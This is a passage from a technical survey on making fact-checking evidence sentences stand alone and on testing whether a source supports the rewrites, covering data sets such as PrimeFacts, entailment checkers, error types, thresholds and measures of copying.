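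The molecular method first prompts the model to use its "world knowledge" to list other people with the same name and to choose a type of detail, such as occupation, that tells them apart. It then uses a second prompt to have the model add that detail with the help of the surrounding text. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, object that this relies on the model's memory and can introduce errors. Using memory to notice an ambiguity seems harmless, but if the text does not give the person's occupation, the model may supply one, because neither prompt covers that case.

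Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's system, discards a sentence if readers of the question and context would probably disagree about what it means, even if part of it is clear. The system expands an abbreviation only if the full form appears in the question or context.

They also suggest judging whether a claim has enough context by asking whether adding more would change the verdict. "The court" needs no explanation in a sentence about the decision to halt the Florida recount and secure Bush's presidency, since only one court fits. By contrast, "John Smith supports government regulations" needs more context, because the original sentence concerned a podcast about electric vehicles. Without that context, a fact-checker who found Smith opposing healthcare regulation could wrongly reject the claim.

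### How PrimeFacts turns articles into evidence

Sahitaj and colleagues made these choices on a large scale in PrimeFacts, their data set of PolitiFact articles by 661 journalists. Software split each article into sentences, labeled them with letters, and removed those that stated the verdict, so that reader models could not simply look up the answer. From the sentences with a link, it kept those whose source the journalist had also named in the article's reference list. This produced 49,718 linked sentences, or nearly four per article, and three versions of the evidence:

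- *Mode A* copies each linked sentence as it stands.
- *Mode B* rewrites each linked sentence to stand alone.
- *Mode C* ignores the links. A model reads the article and writes its own standalone statements, up to the number of linked sentences in that article, and cites one sentence in support of each.

In mode B, the rewriting model receives the claim that the article checks, the whole article, and the target sentence with its letter. It is prompted to write one sentence that stands alone, "explicitly preserving or adding entities, numbers, dates" that make it clear. Sahitaj and colleagues say they told the model to add only necessary details, but the printed instructions do not require those details to come from the article. The model also has no way to flag that a sentence cannot stand alone, so it has to produce a rewrite even in the hardest cases.

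A model that is shown the claim may also copy parts of it into the evidence meant to test it. Suppose the claim is "The governor's tax cuts doubled unemployment" and the sentence is "The rate doubled in 2016." The model may use the claim's wording to explain "the rate" and mention the tax cuts, although the journalist's source gave only a figure. This would also make the evidence easier to find in the later search experiments, which use the claim as the query.

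Sahitaj and colleagues acknowledge that mode C may benefit from sharing words with the claim. The same could be true of mode B, since its model also sees the claim. They report no comparison with a model that rewrote the sentences without seeing the claim, so the size of the effect is unknown. Withholding the claim from the model would be an easy precaution, because the article usually contains everything needed to resolve a pronoun. Some risk would remain, because a fact-checking article normally quotes the claim.

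### Six ways a rewrite goes wrong

The wrestling and dulaglutide examples below come from published studies, and the example about taking office adapts one from Sahitaj and colleagues. The unemployment examples are constructed.

| Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong referent | "He began his wrestling career." | "Fuerza Guerrera, also known as Juan Conrado Aguilar Jáuregui, began his wrestling career." |
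| Detail from the model's memory | "He took office in 2019", in an article that gives no month | "Volodymyr Zelenskyy took office in May 2019" |
| Wording taken from the claim | "The rate doubled in 2016." | "The governor's tax cuts doubled the unemployment rate in 2016." |
| Lost qualifier | Two weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes | Dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for them |
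| Lost attribution | "The senator said that the rate had doubled." | "The unemployment rate doubled." |
| Two facts wrongly joined | "The rate doubled in 2016. Benefits fell by a tenth in 2018." | "In 2016, unemployment doubled and benefits fell by a tenth." |

The wrestling example comes from *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024). The second name belongs to a different Mexican wrestler. An automatic checker accepted the short sentence but rejected the rewrite, so adding the wrong name made a correct fact fail the check. The name may have come from the rewriting model's memory or from the machine-written biography it was working on. Readers can't tell which from the output alone, so it helps if the model records the source of each addition.

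To remedy this, Wanner and colleagues give the checker both versions and ask it to judge only the short one, with the longer one as context. The checker then accepted the wrestling fact, but this method leaves the additions unchecked. In another of their examples, the rewrite wrongly calls Prince Daniel of Sweden a sibling of Prince Carl Philip, whose sister he is married to, and the checker accepted it with either method. The remedy suits a system that only needs a verdict on the short fact, but people who read rewritten evidence also see the additions, so those need checking too.

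Lost attribution is especially serious in fact-checking, because journalists quote many statements to refute them. Sometimes the source itself is unclear about who is making a claim. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence in which John emphasized the support he had received from executives, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". John may have made the point about mentorship, or the writer may have inferred it, so a rewrite that attributes it to John adds something the source doesn't establish.

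Models can also join facts about different people. Some of the biographies in Gunjal and Durrett's second experiment switch without warning from one person to a namesake. In a test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy fell sharply for every method at the switch, and the simple and SAFE prompts did worse there than no rewriting. The rewrites had presumably attached the new fact to the earlier person's name. Mode C of PrimeFacts makes wrongly joined facts hard to spot, because each statement cites only one sentence even if it combines several.

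### Lost qualifiers in summaries of science

The most extensive evidence on lost qualifiers comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles, and looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: turning a finding about the people studied into a general statement, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a description into a recommendation. For instance, one abstract said its results supported the use of the Mediterranean diet for patients with heart disease, and the summary said the diet "should be considered".

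The table shows how often the newer models made a broader statement than the original, for 100 medical abstracts. The prompt for the last column also included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | Not tested |
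| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely for every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, but they did not test this explanation. Lowering the temperature, which controls randomness, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

Summaries can avoid this fault. Experts' summaries of 100 of the medical articles, written for the journal digest *NEJM Journal Watch*, did not have significantly broader conclusions than the originals. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries.

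These rates come from much older models writing free summaries, which leave more room to generalize than a one-sentence rewrite does, so they may not hold for rewrites by current models. They also include mild changes, such as from coffee "did not" increase irregular heartbeats to coffee "does not". Still, a reader who sees only "does not" cannot tell that the claim rests on a single trial.

A prompt can specify what a rewrite must keep instead of asking for accuracy in general. One prompt in *KEEP-Bench* (2026), which tests how well evidence survives compression, includes the instruction "do not omit the condition if the answer depends on it". *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) includes a checklist for finished rewrites, which covers whether the qualifiers are sufficient, whether references are explicit, and whether anything lacks a basis in the input.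 Peters and Chin-Yee did not test instructions this specific, so their result is not evidence against such instructions.

### Choosing the text to check against

As the unemployment example showed, a checker that is given less text than the rewriter will reject good rewrites. Metropolitansky and Larson avoided this when they compared four methods of extracting claims. For example, SAFE's rewriter is given the whole answer, so they checked its claims against the whole answer, not just the few sentences before each claim. With this kind of check, the source supported 89.1% to 99.2% of the claims, depending on the method. Sahitaj and colleagues, by contrast, compared each rewrite with only the linked sentence.

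If the checker is given more of the source than the rewriter was, it may approve a lucky guess. The models that Choi and colleagues trained received only the page title, section headings and one paragraph, although annotators in the pilot had needed the full page for 10–20% of the sentences. When a model lacks the context it needs, it can leave the sentence unclear or guess, and a check against the full page will pass a guess that happens to match something further down.

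The claim or question needs separate treatment because the rewriter may see it even though it is not part of the source. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, a question about celebrities' views on the Middle East turns "John has called for peace" into "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". Both their check and the checklist in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* allow such additions from the question. This is reasonable for an answer, which takes its question for granted, but unsafe in fact-checking, where the claim may be false. The brackets are worth using in either case because they show which words the model added.

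Some parts of a paper can also be poor sources for a rewrite. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a language model usually judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. The study covered one model and a few journals from one publisher. If the pattern is general, a rewrite can be faithful to an abstract and still overstate the paper, so evidence should be labelled as coming from the abstract or from the body of the paper.

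Outsiders can repeat a check only if they have the text the model read. The public version of *PrimeFacts* includes the evidence and each article's URL but omits the articles for copyright reasons, so researchers must request them. The current page at a URL may differ from the version the model read.

The resulting rule is that every addition must come from the stated source, and that the check must use the same source text that the rewriter saw. For a system like PrimeFacts, this would mean the following:

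1. Give the rewriter the article and the target sentence, but not the claim.
2. Require it to mark each addition and cite the sentence in the article that supports it.
3. Tell it to keep the speaker, the date, the group studied and any condition or expression of doubt.
4. Let it return nothing if the article does not settle what the sentence means.
5. Save the exact text that the rewriter received, and check the whole rewrite against it. If the article only quotes a statement, the rewrite must still say who made it.

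## Testing whether the source supports the rewrite

Software can search a source for a quotation but not for a rewrite, since a good rewrite uses different words. Instead, it must estimate whether the source entails the rewrite. The test has five steps:

1. Split the rewrite into units to check, usually sentences.
2. Choose the source text, which should be the exact text that the rewriter received. Divide it into passages if it is too long for the checker.
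3. Give the checker a passage as the premise (the text a reader accepts) and a unit as the hypothesis (the text that should follow from it). Swapping the two would measure preservation, as Sahitaj and colleagues do in DFS.
4. Combine the scores, first across passages and then across units.
5. Accept the rewrite if the combined score reaches a threshold.

Many entailment models divide their probability among three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. Neutral means that the premise neither entails nor contradicts the claim. Invented details are often neutral. For example, the article about Zac Goldsmith gave no year for the election, so "2016" is neutral. A test of support must therefore reject neutral units as well as contradicted ones. The system in *ENOKI* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026), which marks the unsupported parts of an answer, does this by adding the probabilities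 of "neutral" and "contradiction".

### A worked example

Suppose that an article about one state contains three passages:

- *A:* "The state's unemployment rate doubled in 2016, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics."
- *B:* "The governor blamed the closure of two car plants."
- *C:* "In 2018, the legislature cut unemployment benefits by a tenth."

A model rewrites this as "The state's jobless rate doubled in 2016. The governor resigned over the figures." The article does not mention a resignation. A checker might give these probabilities of entailment:

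| Sentence in the rewrite | A | B | C | Best passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The state's jobless rate doubled in 2016." | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| "The governor resigned over the figures." | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

One passage is enough to support a sentence, so each sentence gets its highest score across the passages. Averaging the scores instead would give the first sentence only 0.35 and reject it because the article also covers other subjects.

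The two sentence scores, 0.96 and 0.12, can be combined by taking their mean or their minimum. The mean is 0.54, which passes a threshold of 0.5 despite the invented resignation. The minimum is 0.12, which fails. In a longer rewrite, one invention lowers the mean even less. Nine sentences at 0.96 and one at 0.12 have a mean of 0.88. If *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that passage *j* entails sentence *i*, the strict score, which uses the minimum, is minᵢ maxⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ.

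Averages are still common. *PrefixNLI* (2025) scores each summary by the share of its sentences that a checker accepts. This score is reasonable for comparing systems over many documents, but it isn't a good way to decide whether a single piece of evidence is safe to pass on.

The strict score can reject fully supported rewrites, because errors accumulate across sentences. If a checker accepts 90% of supported sentences and its errors are independent, it will accept only 59% of rewrites with five supported sentences. Taking the best passage has the opposite effect, making the checker more likely to accept invented sentences. If it wrongly accepts an invented sentence for 2% of passages, it has a 33% chance of accepting that sentence when the source has 20 passages. Real errors are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they are a reason to keep rewrites short and to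 leave irrelevant passages out of the check.

People also seem to average over sentences when they judge a whole summary. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, studied four benchmarks in which annotators gave each summary a single label. They had five language models judge every sentence, then compared the human labels with the mean and the minimum of those judgements. The human labels correlated better with the mean for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. On one benchmark, 40% of the summaries that people labelled faithful contained a sentence that all five models rejected. An annotator reviewed 28 of these sentences and agreed that 22 were unfaithful. A checker can therefore do well on such a benchmark even if it misses single inventions, and a stricter checker loses marks for correctly flagging them.

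### How the checkers work

The oldest kind of checker still in use is the sentence-pair entailment model, which learns from short pairs like those in Poliak's survey. Long sources have to be split up. Rykov and colleagues use chunks as long as the model can take, overlapping by one sentence so that neighbouring sentences are less likely to be separated, and keep the best score. SummaC (2022) adapted sentence-pair models to whole documents, but Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *FaithLens* that this approach struggles with fine-grained errors and with the variety of errors across tasks.

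Entailment measures also did poorly on summaries of clinical trials. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), the best of three measures correlated at only 0.30 with human ratings of faithfulness, over 51 pairs of texts. The correlations were weakest for unsupported claims, the fault that matters most here.

A second kind of checker learns from longer texts and reads the document and the claim together. AlignScore (2023) is a small model with 355 million parameters, trained on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks. A large language model generated just 35,000 training examples for the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck (2024).

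FaithLens, a model with 8 billion parameters, also explains its verdicts. Si and colleagues had a larger model write explanations for existing training examples. They discarded an example if the larger model reached the wrong verdict or if its explanation did not make the right verdict more probable. They also filtered the examples for variety. In a further round of training, FaithLens received a reward for each correct verdict and another if its explanation led an untrained model to the correct verdict. Without the filtering, its average score (on the scale in the table below) fell from 86.4 to 81.2.

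The third option is to prompt a general language model to act as a judge. In *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2026) ask a model whether the source supports a statement and use the probability that the answer begins with "Yes" as the score. Some commercial models return only the answer, without its probability, so there is no score to compare with a threshold. In 2026, several companies released "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and generate no text.

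A judge can also use the text around a sentence. Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, removed a citation from machine-written explanations and asked people and models which sentences it belonged to. GPT-4's agreement with people was 0.65, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.34 and 0.29 for two entailment models. Part of the gap may come from missing context, because GPT-4 was given the whole explanation and the entailment models were given one sentence at a time. Entailment models should be at less of a disadvantage when a rewrite makes sense on its own.

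### Current accuracy

The usual benchmark is LLM-AggreFact, which combines eleven data sets of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The data sets include summaries of news and meetings, and answers based on retrieved documents. Si and colleagues used a cleaned version, because earlier researchers had judged 9.1% of the original examples ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled. They also added HoVer, where checking a claim requires combining several facts. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, on a scale from 0 to 100.

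| Checker | Kind | Average over 12 data sets | HoVer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | General model | 56.3 | 63.6 |
| AlignScore | Specialised | 75.6 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o | General model | 76.1 | 73.6 |
| MiniCheck (7B) | Specialised | 80.7 | 74.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | General model | 84.4 | 80.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | General model | 86.1 | 82.9 |
| FaithLens (8B) | Specialised | 86.4 | 82.9 |

FaithLens was trained from Llama-3.1-8B, so training accounts for all of the 30-point difference between the two models. Checking 1,200 examples cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

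More recently, in *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested their company's system on the original benchmark and compared it with the public leaderboard as of 15 November 2026. The leaderboard uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so guessing scores 50. These figures are not comparable with those in the table above because both the measure and the labels differ.

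GauntletScore and the decision model nimble-v4-max both scored 79.5, and the next four systems scored between 78.5 and 79.0. GauntletScore's 95% interval runs from 78.5 to 80.5, so the order of the leaders means little. Scores varied far more between data sets. GauntletScore scored 90.6 on REVEAL but 60.0 on ExpertQA, where the other leading systems also scored about 60. A high average therefore doesn't guarantee that a checker will work on a new kind of document.

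Two checkers with similar scores can also make different errors. GauntletScore runs each claim through two fast decision models, then uses a slower general model unless both give high confidence that the source supports the claim. Used alone, the fast models accepted about 89% of supported claims but caught only about 67% of unsupported ones. The slower model was stricter. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it scored 79.6 alone and the full system scored 80.0, a difference that was not significant.

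The fast models were most useful when they agreed. For 20% of the claims, both models predicted support with high confidence, and 98.7% of those claims were supported. A designer could use two fast models to clear the easy cases and reserve more thorough checks for the rest.

### Sentences, facts and single relations

A sentence that fails the test may be mostly true to its source, so checking smaller units helps to find the fault. Cattan and colleagues compare several kinds of unit on a news summary about a man who had measles when he died. The article reported that a post-mortem could not establish whether measles was the main cause of death, and that an inquest would open the following Tuesday. According to the summary, the man "died of measles", the inquest had already opened, and the post-mortem had failed to establish how he caught the illness.

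One option is to split the summary into atomic facts and check each against the source. Here the source supports only one of the five facts, that a post-mortem examination took place. But one of the other facts, "The man died of measles", still combines his death with its cause, and only the cause is unsupported.

Cattan and colleagues' method, QASemConsistency, separates supported relations from unsupported ones by writing each relation between a predicate (usually a verb) and one of its arguments as a question and answer. The source supports "Who died? A man" but not "How someone died? From measles". In total, it supports seven of the twelve relations.

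The same summary, checked against the same source, therefore scores 0.20 with one kind of unit and 0.58 with the other. Proportions of supported units are comparable only if the units are the same. The strict verdict is the same either way in this case, because at least one unit fails under both methods.

Checking smaller units can also expose errors that people miss. In the study's data, 27% of predicates had both supported and unsupported relations. The researchers found unsupported relations in 10 of 74 summaries that earlier annotators had judged fully supported, and a review confirmed errors in 7 of those 10. One summary described the United States as leaving talks with Russia intended "to try to broker" a cessation of hostilities in Syria, but the talks were meant to sustain a cessation that already existed.

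Models can check such small units, though not perfectly. GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy between 75.7 and 82.4 on the study's three data sets, and a small version of MiniCheck scored between 70.4 and 78.0. Gemma 2 9B's balanced accuracy fell by 3.3 to 6.3 points when the researchers turned the questions and answers into ordinary statements.

Splitting a claim into smaller facts does little to improve the overall verdict. Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 break the claims in their benchmark into atomic facts and counted a claim as supported only if every fact passed. None of the ten checkers' scores changed by more than 0.6 points. Splitting is therefore worth the effort mainly when someone needs to know which part of a rewrite to correct.

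Rykov and colleagues build their units in increasing detail to locate an error as narrowly as possible. If the source says that people cultivate enoki mushrooms in China and the answer says "northern China", their system checks "cultivated in China" and then "cultivated in northern China". Only the second check fails, so the system marks "northern" as the error.

Splitting a text into facts can separate a pronoun from the name it refers to, so Rykov and colleagues tried replacing pronouns with names before extracting facts. On RAGTruth, a set of answers based on retrieved documents, the F1 score for locating unsupported text rose from 27.87 to 30.92. On HalluEntity, the replacement slightly reduced the system's ability to rank unsupported content above supported content, from 76.41 to 75.83 on a scale where 50 is chance. Results on two other sets moved by about a quarter of a point, one up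 and one down. The researchers suggest that the step helps when statements depend on earlier sentences, but that wrong substitutions hurt results when the text already uses names, and they made it optional. The step is probably unnecessary for rewrites that already stand alone.

### Shared words

Entailment models may score a hypothesis higher because it uses the same words as the premise. "The governor criticised the senator" and "The senator criticised the governor" contain the same words, but neither entails the other. In each pair in HANS, a test set from 2019, the second sentence reuses words from the first but only sometimes follows from it. Sahitaj and colleagues cite 2018 work by Naik and colleagues on the same weakness as a reason for including overlap in DFS.

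The effect persists in larger models. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models usually did better on inference questions about metaphors when the two texts shared more words than when one was a paraphrase. Sentence length also varied, so overlap may not fully explain the difference. A model checking rewrites might therefore pass a near copy with one wrong word and reject a sound paraphrase.

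A simple control is to test how well a program does by counting shared words alone. For *SEA-NLI* (2026), a set of inference questions about Southeast Asian culture, researchers wrote a program that chose between the three labels using only word overlap. It was right 57% of the time before they filtered the questions and 40% on the final hard set. If the labels are equally common, guessing would be right a third of the time. A checker that scores 60% on the unfiltered questions may have learned little beyond counting words.

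A designer can also test a checker directly by writing two new versions of each of a few dozen supported rewrites. One version keeps almost all the source's words but reverses who did what, and the other keeps the meaning but shares few words with the source. A good checker rejects the first and accepts the second.

Two texts can be similar in general meaning without one entailing the other. Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, scored responses by their similarity to the source. The scores separated faithful from unfaithful responses no better than chance, because both kinds used the same vocabulary.

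### Lost qualifiers

Omitting a detail often leaves a statement that the source still supports, as when "northern China" becomes "China". But omitting a condition can present a hypothesis as a fact. In *Truth or Mirage?*, Scirè, Bejgu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 extract claims from a passage about what would happen "if interest rates were the main motive for international investment". One of the claims was "Interest rates motivate international investment". The passage does not entail this claim, so a support test should reject it.

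Whether a checker flags an added detail may depend on the labels it was trained on. Under the annotation rules in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), a summary sentence counts as consistent even if it omits some or all specific details. It can also replace broader terms with more specific ones, provided that it maintains the original information. An annotator following these rules could reasonably accept "northern China", an addition that Rykov and colleagues would mark as unsupported.

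Researchers can test for this weakness by deleting qualifiers such as "may", "if", "some" or "according to" from sentences and comparing the scores before and after. The score should fall sharply when the deletion makes the claim stronger. It doesn't have to fall when the shorter sentence still follows from the source, as when a year is dropped. Catching that kind of loss requires a separate check for missing details.

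### Evidence spread over passages

Checking a rewrite against only the best-matching passage works only if that passage contains everything needed to support it. A decontextualized sentence often draws on two or more passages, so a checker that scores each one separately may give them all low scores and reject a good rewrite.

Checkers differ on claims of this kind. In the table's HoVer results, MiniCheck scored 5.8 points below its own average and FaithLens 3.5 points below. A developer can test a particular checker by scoring the same claim with two supporting passages in one input and then in separate inputs. If the score is much higher when the passages are together, the system should join them before checking. If the rewriter has cited a sentence for each addition, as the previous section recommends, the software can put the cited sentences next to the target sentence.

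A checker given a longer source may still fail to use the right part. In one of Scirè and colleagues' tests, models had to find a false statement in a short text using 30 retrieved passages. The passages contained the necessary evidence about 95% of the time. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy rose from 60.8 to 68.0 with the passages, but Llama-3.3-70B's stayed at about 59.

### Clues in the rewrite alone

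A checker can get good results without using the source if invented statements tend to look different from supported ones. Chundru and Biswas tested for this by removing the source from the input of their trained detector. The table shows its F1 scores on HaluEval, a benchmark in which ChatGPT was instructed to write the unfaithful responses.

| Task | With the source | Without the source |
|---|---|---|
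| Question answering | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Dialogue | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Summarization | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Overall | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Chundru and Biswas interpret the overall drop as confirmation that the detector performs "genuine entailment reasoning", but this is convincing only for summaries. Half of the responses are unfaithful, so a program that called every response unfaithful would score an F1 of 0.67, not far below the detector's 0.73 for summaries without their source. For question answering, removing the source made almost no difference, so the score of 0.97 is little evidence that the detector checks support. It probably recognised implausible answers, or habits in how ChatGPT writes false ones.

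Such clues may not work on other material. The same detector labeled nearly all the claims in a biomedical set unfaithful, and only 35% of its labels were correct. Biomedical vocabulary and hedged wording may also have contributed to the errors.

Every evaluation of a checker should include the test without the source. A useful second test pairs each supported rewrite with the wrong article. Almost all of these pairs should fail, and any that pass show that the checker is relying on plausibility or general knowledge.

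### True and falsified paraphrases

LLM-Oasis, the data set in *Truth or Mirage?*, offers a way to control for shared words and style. It has 81,275 pairs of texts, each based on five sentences from a Wikipedia page. Scirè and colleagues had GPT-4 carry out four steps for each pair:

1. Extract the claims in the passage.
2. Change one important claim so that it becomes false.
3. Write a paraphrase of the passage with the same meaning and as little shared wording as possible.
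4. Write a second version of the paraphrase that includes the false claim and is otherwise as similar as possible.

In one pair, both texts describe the Amazon rainforest in nearly the same words, but the true one places 60% of it in Brazil and the false one places most of it in Peru. Neither overlap with the source nor general style helps much to tell them apart.

Five linguists checked 1,750 examples of each step. They accepted 98.6% of the falsified claims, 90.4% of the true paraphrases and 89.2% of the false texts. Some paraphrases left out a detail, such as the month in which Boris Yeltsin formed the Russian armed forces. Some falsifications didn't change the meaning, such as when "authored the exclusive piece" became "wrote the exclusive piece". The researchers excluded these errors from their test set.

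GPT-4o reached a balanced accuracy of 89.5 when it checked single claims against the true paraphrase, and 93.9 when it explained its reasoning first. A specialised model with only 0.4 billion parameters scored 93.3. The score for whole texts with retrieved passages was only 68.0, which suggests that checking short units against the right evidence is a large part of the solution.

However, these scores may be too optimistic for rewritten evidence. The false claims contradict the source, and contradictions are easier to identify than details the source does not mention. The prompt also forbade changes to names, dates and numbers (the Peru example breaks this rule), but a rewriter is likely to add such details. Scirè and colleagues' own checking procedure accepts a claim if every passage is neutral towards it. That may be reasonable for finding falsehoods, but it would accept "2016" in the summary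 about Zac Goldsmith.

A designer could adapt the method by taking supported rewrites and adding one plausible detail that the source lacks, such as a month, a job title or a middle name. Pairing each supported rewrite with its altered version would test directly for invention.

### When false alarms must be rare

Many studies use a threshold of 0.5, but that value isn't right for every use. To locate the unsupported parts of an answer, Rykov and colleagues use the threshold that gives the best F1 score on training data, or 0.5 if they have no training data. To judge whole sentences, they use 0.5. For an extraction system, the threshold should depend on the relative harm of the two kinds of error. A missed invention may mislead the reader, while a false alarm discards good evidence or sends it to a person for review.

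False alarms are a particular problem for judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested such judges on answers based on supplied documents. At the usual threshold, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters caught 82.9% of the unfaithful answers but also flagged 17.3% of the faithful ones. When the researchers raised the threshold so that the model flagged at most 1% of faithful answers, it caught only 35.4% of the unfaithful ones.

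If 100 of 1,000 rewrites contained an invention, the usual threshold would catch about 83 of them and raise 156 false alarms, so nearly two-thirds of the warnings would be wrong. The strict threshold would raise at most 9 false alarms but miss about 65 inventions. The assumed rate of 10% is within the range that Hobbs and Hinson report from a leaderboard of summaries in October 2026, where the newest models from four leading companies had error rates between 6.5% and 19.2%.

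Reasoning improved the same models' overall accuracy, but at the strict threshold they usually caught more unfaithful answers without it. Chegini and colleagues attribute this to high confidence in wrong verdicts. As a model reasoned towards a false alarm, the probability it assigned to that verdict tended to rise towards certainty. Its errors then scored as high as its correct verdicts, so no threshold could separate them.

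In one exception, on questions about COVID-19, the reasoning model QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unfaithful answers at the strict threshold with reasoning and 26.6% without it. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised the share caught to 79.2%, and on the other data sets the average generally did at least as well as the better mode. Averaging requires running the judge twice, so it may be worthwhile only for rewrites that a checker that uses less compute has not already cleared.

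## Measuring copying and combining it with support

A rewrite that just copies its source passes any support test, so evaluators also measure how much of a rewrite's wording comes from the source. Some combine this measure with an entailment score.

### Counting copied words

The simplest measure of copying is overlap, the fraction of the rewrite's words that match words in the source. In the unemployment example, the source sentence is "The rate doubled in 2016", and the good rewrite is "The unemployment rate doubled in 2016, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics". Five of the rewrite's 13 words match the source, so its overlap is 0.38. Each source word can match only once, so the rewrite's second "the" counts as new.

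Overlap ignores word order, so "The senator criticised the governor" has an overlap of 1 with "The governor criticised the senator". Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, a data set of 1.3 million news summaries, introduced two measures based on copied stretches of text. Software reads the summary from left to right. At each word, it looks for the longest stretch starting there that also appears in the source, marks that stretch as a copied fragment, and continues after it. A word with no match counts as new. If |*S*| is the number of words in the summary and |*f*| is the number of words in a fragment, then:

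- coverage = Σ|*f*| / |*S*|, the share of words that belong to a copied fragment
- density = Σ|*f*|² / |*S*|, the average length of the fragment that each word belongs to, with new words counting as zero

In their example, a ten-word summary contains one copied fragment of three words and one of four. Its coverage is (3 + 4)/10 = 0.7, and its density is (9 + 16)/10 = 2.5. If the seven copied words were all separate fragments, coverage would still be 0.7, but density would fall to 0.7. The reversed sentence about the senator has a coverage of 1 but a density of only 1.8, compared with a density of 5 for an exact copy.

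Many studies instead report new n-grams, the share of sequences of *n* words in the output that do not occur in the source. Others report the longest shared span, the longest unbroken run of words that appears in both texts. The table applies these measures to three versions of the source sentence.

| Measure | Verbatim copy | "In 2016, the rate doubled." | The good rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/13 |
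| Coverage | 5/5 | 5/5 | 6/13 |
| Density | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| New two-word sequences | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 9 of 12 |
| Longest shared span | 5 words | 3 words | 4 words |

Coverage is slightly higher than overlap for the good rewrite because both instances of "the" can match the same source word.

Measures based on unbroken runs of copied words can miss a long copy if a few words in it are changed. *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Dreyer, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a 15-word passage about a court that "reserved its verdict". The output changes only "verdict" to "decision" and "which" to "that". The longest unbroken shared span is five words, but 13 of the 15 words appear in the same order in both texts. The paper's measure, MINT, therefore takes the harmonic mean of five shares: the shares of one-, two-, three-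 and four-word sequences that are copied, and the share of words in the longest series that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. It subtracts the result from 1, so a higher score means less copying. The good rewrite scores about 0.8.

Common words such as "the" and "in" can inflate all of these measures when the source is long. To avoid this, *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) counts only verbatim matches of at least five words, and calls a sentence copied if such matches contain at least half of its words. This rule suits long answers better than single sentences. Under it, the good rewrite copies nothing, because its longest match with the source sentence is four words.

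The result also depends on which text is used as the source. The article may contain the phrases "the unemployment rate" and "according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics", so the same rewrite could have a coverage close to 1 against the whole article. Comparing the rewrite with the source sentence measures how much the rewriter changed, while comparing it with the article measures how much the rewriter put in its own words.

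### Why copying raises faithfulness scores

Pham and colleagues express the effect of copying as an equation. Suppose a system's score *R* is the share of its sentences that the source supports. Let *s*<sub>c</sub> be the share of copied sentences that have support, *s*<sub>a</sub> the same share for sentences in the system's own words, and *ρ* the proportion of sentences that it copies. Then:

*R* = *s*<sub>a</sub> + *ρ*(*s*<sub>c</sub> − *s*<sub>a</sub>)

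In RAGTruth, the set of answers based on retrieved documents, human annotators found that 12.2% of the sentences in the systems' own words were unsupported by the source, compared with 1.9% of the copied ones. At those rates, the share of supported sentences would be 87.8% for a system that copies nothing, 93.0% for one that copies half its sentences, and 98.1% for one that copies everything. A system can therefore raise its score by copying more, without getting better at writing supported sentences of its own.

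Automatic checkers can exaggerate the advantage of copying. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, compared two checkers, FactCC and DAE, with human ratings of summaries from 16 systems. FactCC's scores correlated more strongly with density (0.59) than with the human ratings (0.36), as did DAE's (0.76 and 0.38). Density alone identified the more faithful of two systems in 81.0% of pairs, about as often as DAE (80.4%).

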